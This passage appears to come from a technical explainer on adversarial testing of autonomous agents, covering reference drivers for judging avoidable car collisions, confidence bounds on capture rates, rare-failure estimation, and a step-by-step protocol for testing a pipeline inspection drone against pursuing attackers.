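Some researchers build the reference driver into the search for failures. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) train a simulated car to cause collisions and count a collision against the system under test only if a competent driver would have avoided it. They used three reference drivers to check the collisions in city traffic.

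| Reference | Share of collisions it would have avoided |
|---|---|
| Anticipating driver from Regulation 157 | 88.7% |
| Japanese driver model | 79.7% |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of safe-distance rules | 97.1% |
| All three | 73.8% |
| At least one | 97.8% |

The 88.7% is about twice the figure for the best rival attack method. It measures the quality of the attacks, not the safety of the car. In the table, the share of the same collisions judged avoidable can be 80% or 97%, depending on the reference driver. On roundabouts the anticipating driver would have avoided only 57.5% of collisions, perhaps because it responds by braking and many roundabout conflicts come from the side.

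*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a simpler test. A collision is avoidable if, at any instant, the car had at least 5 metres of space to one side or a clear distance ahead of more than

$$\frac{v^2}{2 \times 6.5} + 1.5$$

metres, where $v$ is its speed in metres per second. At 60 kilometres per hour this is about 23 metres. The formula allows no time to react, and "at any instant" could include moments before the other car did anything threatening. *Teach-to-Crash* sensibly treats the result as only weak evidence of a fault that engineers could correct.

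*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) constrains the attacker while it drives. Twice a second, a model trained on real traffic ranks 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning by how likely a human driver is to choose them, and the attacker may use only the top 20. It picks the one that brings it closest to the car under test, excluding any that a second network predicts would make a crash inevitable. That network estimates the driving equivalent of the escapable starts. It learned from 300,000 simulated interactions and can mistake an avoidable crash for an inevitable one, or the reverse, so a tester should still check the crashes with a reference driver.

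### Is realism a fair limit?

A test has to be realistic to support a claim about ordinary opponents. Realism also makes failures more useful to engineers, who have little reason to fix a crash that depends on a car moving sideways.

For a claim about attackers, however, a model of ordinary behaviour can exclude the behaviour the test should look for. A driver who wants to cause a crash can choose the 500th most likely manoeuvre. Similarly, a filter based on good human play would probably have ruled out the ring attack on Go programs, yet a person could learn it and win with it.

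A reasonable compromise is to make an attacking pursuer obey physics and give it only the speed, sensors and practice that the threat model allows, but let it fly in any style, however strange. Limits on style belong in the test against ordinary opponents.

### How many chases are enough?

If the pursuer fails to catch the agent in 300 independent chases, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true capture rate is below about 1%. With a capture rate of $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. In general, the 95% bound after $n$ chases without a capture is roughly $3/n$, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 chases.

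The bound applies only to that pursuer and that way of choosing starts. The chases also have to be independent. If both policies are deterministic, 300 chases from the same start are identical and count as one.

If a test allows no captures, even a good agent with a true capture rate of 0.1% would fail about a quarter of the time. A longer test that allows a few captures keeps the same 1% bound and avoids most of these failures.

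| Captures allowed | Chases needed | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% |

Adding pursuers doesn't weaken the bound if the agent must pass against all of them, because an agent with a capture rate of 1% or more against at least one still has at most a 5% chance of passing. Repeated submissions do weaken it. If a developer submits 20 versions that each have a true capture rate of 1%, the chance that at least one gets through 300 chases without a capture is 63%.

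### Estimating rare failures

When failures are very rare, simply repeating a test becomes an impractical way to find them. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 attempts. Even a test of 300,000 attempts, as many as it had trained for, would have had a more than 5% chance of producing no falls.

The researchers solved this by learning from weaker versions of the agent. An agent fails often early in training, so its records from that period show which starting conditions are dangerous. They trained a network on those records to predict the probability of failure, $f(x)$, from the starting condition $x$. To find a failure, they drew many random starts and ran the finished agent from the one with the highest $f(x)$. This typically took 33 attempts instead of 110,000 for the humanoid, and 5 instead of 1,000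 for a simulated racing car.

Dangerous starts are now over-represented, so the tester uses importance sampling to estimate how often the agent fails. The tester accepts each random start with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, then gives each failure less weight the more likely its start was to be accepted.

For example, suppose 1% of a drone's starts are dangerous and lead to capture 4% of the time, while the rest lead to capture 0.01% of the time. If the predictor is accurate, the tester accepts dangerous starts with probability 0.2 and the others with probability 0.01. Dangerous starts then make up about 17% of the chases. A capture from a dangerous start counts as about 0.06 of a capture, and a capture from any other start counts as 1.19. The weighted average is the true overall capture rate, about 0.05%.

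With this method, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 attempts to estimate the racing car's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence. Random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the method needed 15,000 attempts and random testing needed 510,000.

The method depends on the finished agent failing in similar ways to its weaker versions. If it fails in a new way from starts that the predictor scores as low-risk, the tester will rarely try those starts and will probably underestimate the failure rate. Running ordinary random tests as well gives some protection against this and at most doubles the amount of testing. The estimate also depends on starts occurring at random, but an attacker may be able to wait for a dangerous one.

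Rutherford and colleagues later proposed a measure that suits this situation better. They run an agent 10 times on each of 10,000 random solvable levels and select the worst 1%, say. They then rerun those levels, because some looked bad only by chance, and report the agent's average success rate on them. In a pursuit test where every start had a true capture rate of 5%, the worst 1% would still show at least 3 captures in the first 10 runs.

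### A worked protocol

The pipeline company could test its claim about plausible attackers in simulation as follows.

1. Write down the claim and the threat model. One attacker, flying the same model of drone and knowing both drones' positions, catches the inspection drone in fewer than 1% of attempts from escapable starts. The attacker can practise against a purchased copy for 50 training runs of 20 million steps each, can't read the network's weights, and gets one real attempt. Engineers can measure what the drones can do, but who might attack, and with how much preparation, is a matter of judgement.

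2. Find the escapable starts. Draw 10,000 random starts from the area where the drone will work, and run several reference evaders from each. Keep a start if one of them escapes the pursuer in at least 9 of 10 chases, and repeat this for each pursuer. An observed escape is solid evidence that escape was possible, but the cut-off of 9 in 10 is a judgement. Report the capture rate from the excluded starts separately, since the operator still faces that risk.

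3. Assemble the pursuers. Include a chaser, a pursuer that leads its target halfway and an interceptor, then five learned pursuers that the developers have never seen, then attackers trained against the frozen drone. There is good evidence for using all these kinds, since evaders that nearly always escape scripted chasers can lose to learned pursuers, and agents that cope with existing opponents can lose to attackers trained against them. The choice of five is a judgement.

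4. Draw the failure curves. Run every pursuer at 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 times the drone's speed, and plot the escape rates of the drone and the best reference evader. For the trained attackers, also plot the highest capture rate found after 1, 5, 10 and 50 training runs. The curves are measurements, but deciding when the search has gone on long enough is a judgement. A drone that is safe at equal speed but loses most chases at 1.2 has little margin if the threat model is slightly wrong.

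5. Fix the pass rule before the final test. Each pursuer, including the worst attacker found, gets 773 new escapable starts at equal speed. The drone passes if it fails at most three times against each of them, counting crashes and exits from the area as failures. The 1% bound follows from arithmetic, but whether 1% is acceptable depends on what a capture would cost.

6. Rerun every failure 20 times with small changes to the start. If the same pursuer wins more than half of these reruns, the drone fails the test, even if it had only one failure in 773. An attacker who can choose when to strike could use that start every time. The reruns provide evidence that a weakness is repeatable, while the threshold of one half is again a judgement.

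7. Allow one submission. If the drone fails and the developers retrain it, test the new version with new starts and new unfamiliar pursuers, and repeat the search for attackers from the beginning. The experience with Go programs is good evidence for repeating the search.
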